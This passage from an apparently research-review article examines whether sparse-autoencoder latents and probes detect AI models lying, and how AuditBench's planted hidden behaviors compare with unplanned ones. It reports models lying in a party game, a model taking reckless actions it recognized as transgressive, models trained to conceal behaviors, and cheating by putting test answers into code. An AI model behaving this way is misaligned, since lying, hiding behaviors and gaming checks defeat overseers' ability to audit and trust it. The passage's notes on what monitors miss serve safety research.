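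In a June 2026 system card, Anthropic reports a similar pattern in Claude Mythos 5. The model still sometimes took reckless actions to complete a user's task, and its activations indicated that it recognized these actions as transgressive.

### Whether latents labeled "deception" respond to lies

Anthropic started with active latents and looked for misconduct. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) instead started with lies and checked which latents were active, which is a better way to find out what a monitor would miss.

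One test is based on a party game. The model reads the record of an invented game in which it secretly leads one side, and the other players then ask which side it is on. Telling the truth would probably make the model lose. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

In a Gemma model, latents with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies. Only a latent for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. The team then steered Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 latents related to deception. The model still lied about its side, whether they turned the latents all the way down or all the way up. By contrast, turning down a latent for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas.

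One likely reason is that the labels come from text that is *about* deception. A latent could respond to a news story about fraud without playing any part when the model itself lies. Selecting latents with contrasting examples might avoid some of these mismatches, as it did for detection in the AXBENCH tests, and could help explain why Anthropic had more success. But the studies used different models, dictionaries and kinds of deception. The party game also had only 2 to 30 trials per model, and lying in a game that encourages it may differ from deceiving a user.

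DeLeeuw and colleagues got more encouraging results when they ignored the labels. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts that offered a chance to trade on inside information. In plots of the SAE latents, responses that made the trade clustered separately from refusals. However, the latents that differed most concerned trading, securities regulation and trade-execution code. Making a trade involves these topics more than refusing does, so the separation is weak evidence of a representation of deception.

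Other experiments suggest that much of the information about lying is in the activations, even if no single latent has a reliable label for it. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared detectors that read Gemma-2-27B's activations with detectors that read SAE latents. The SAE detectors usually did equally well or slightly worse, with some gains on lies that involved pressure to cause harm. Seth and Sankarapu describe another study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of honest ones. Those probes needed examples with known answers, so they can be used to monitor familiar forms of deception, but an auditor can't assume they will work on forms absent from the examples.

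### How planted behaviors differ from unplanned ones

AuditBench uses planted behaviors because a guess can be scored only against a known answer. Some of these behaviors, such as putting test answers into code, resemble problems that arise in ordinary training. Anthropic found that cheating of this general kind became more common during the later training of Claude Mythos Preview.

The way a model acquires a behavior is harder to imitate. Each AuditBench model was trained on thousands of examples or documents about one behavior, and Minder and colleagues found that such narrow training can leave traces that are easy to read. A behavior that emerges gradually from many kinds of data might be much harder to find, and it might have no short description. In AuditBench, "Subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests" is a complete answer, but the reckless actions in Anthropic's model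 depended on the obstacle it faced and how much it deliberated first.

Planting a behavior can also have side effects. The error in AuditBench's training data made many of the affected models continue their replies by inventing the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues fixed this, and three of the retrained models kept an average of 95.4% of the original model's performance on instruction-following tests. But the models still sometimes went off topic or invented facts about themselves. Llama also had faults before the training, and an investigator who correctly reported one would get no credit.

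Planted behaviors aren't always easier to find than accidental ones. These models had unusual training against disclosing their behaviors, while a model that acquired a bias by accident might describe it freely. The investigator's average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviors. This 29-point difference is larger than the 22.5 points gained by adding the best tool to chat. An auditor who trains a practice copy to test a search method should therefore plant the same behavior in several ways, because success on a single copy may depend more on how it was trained than on the method.
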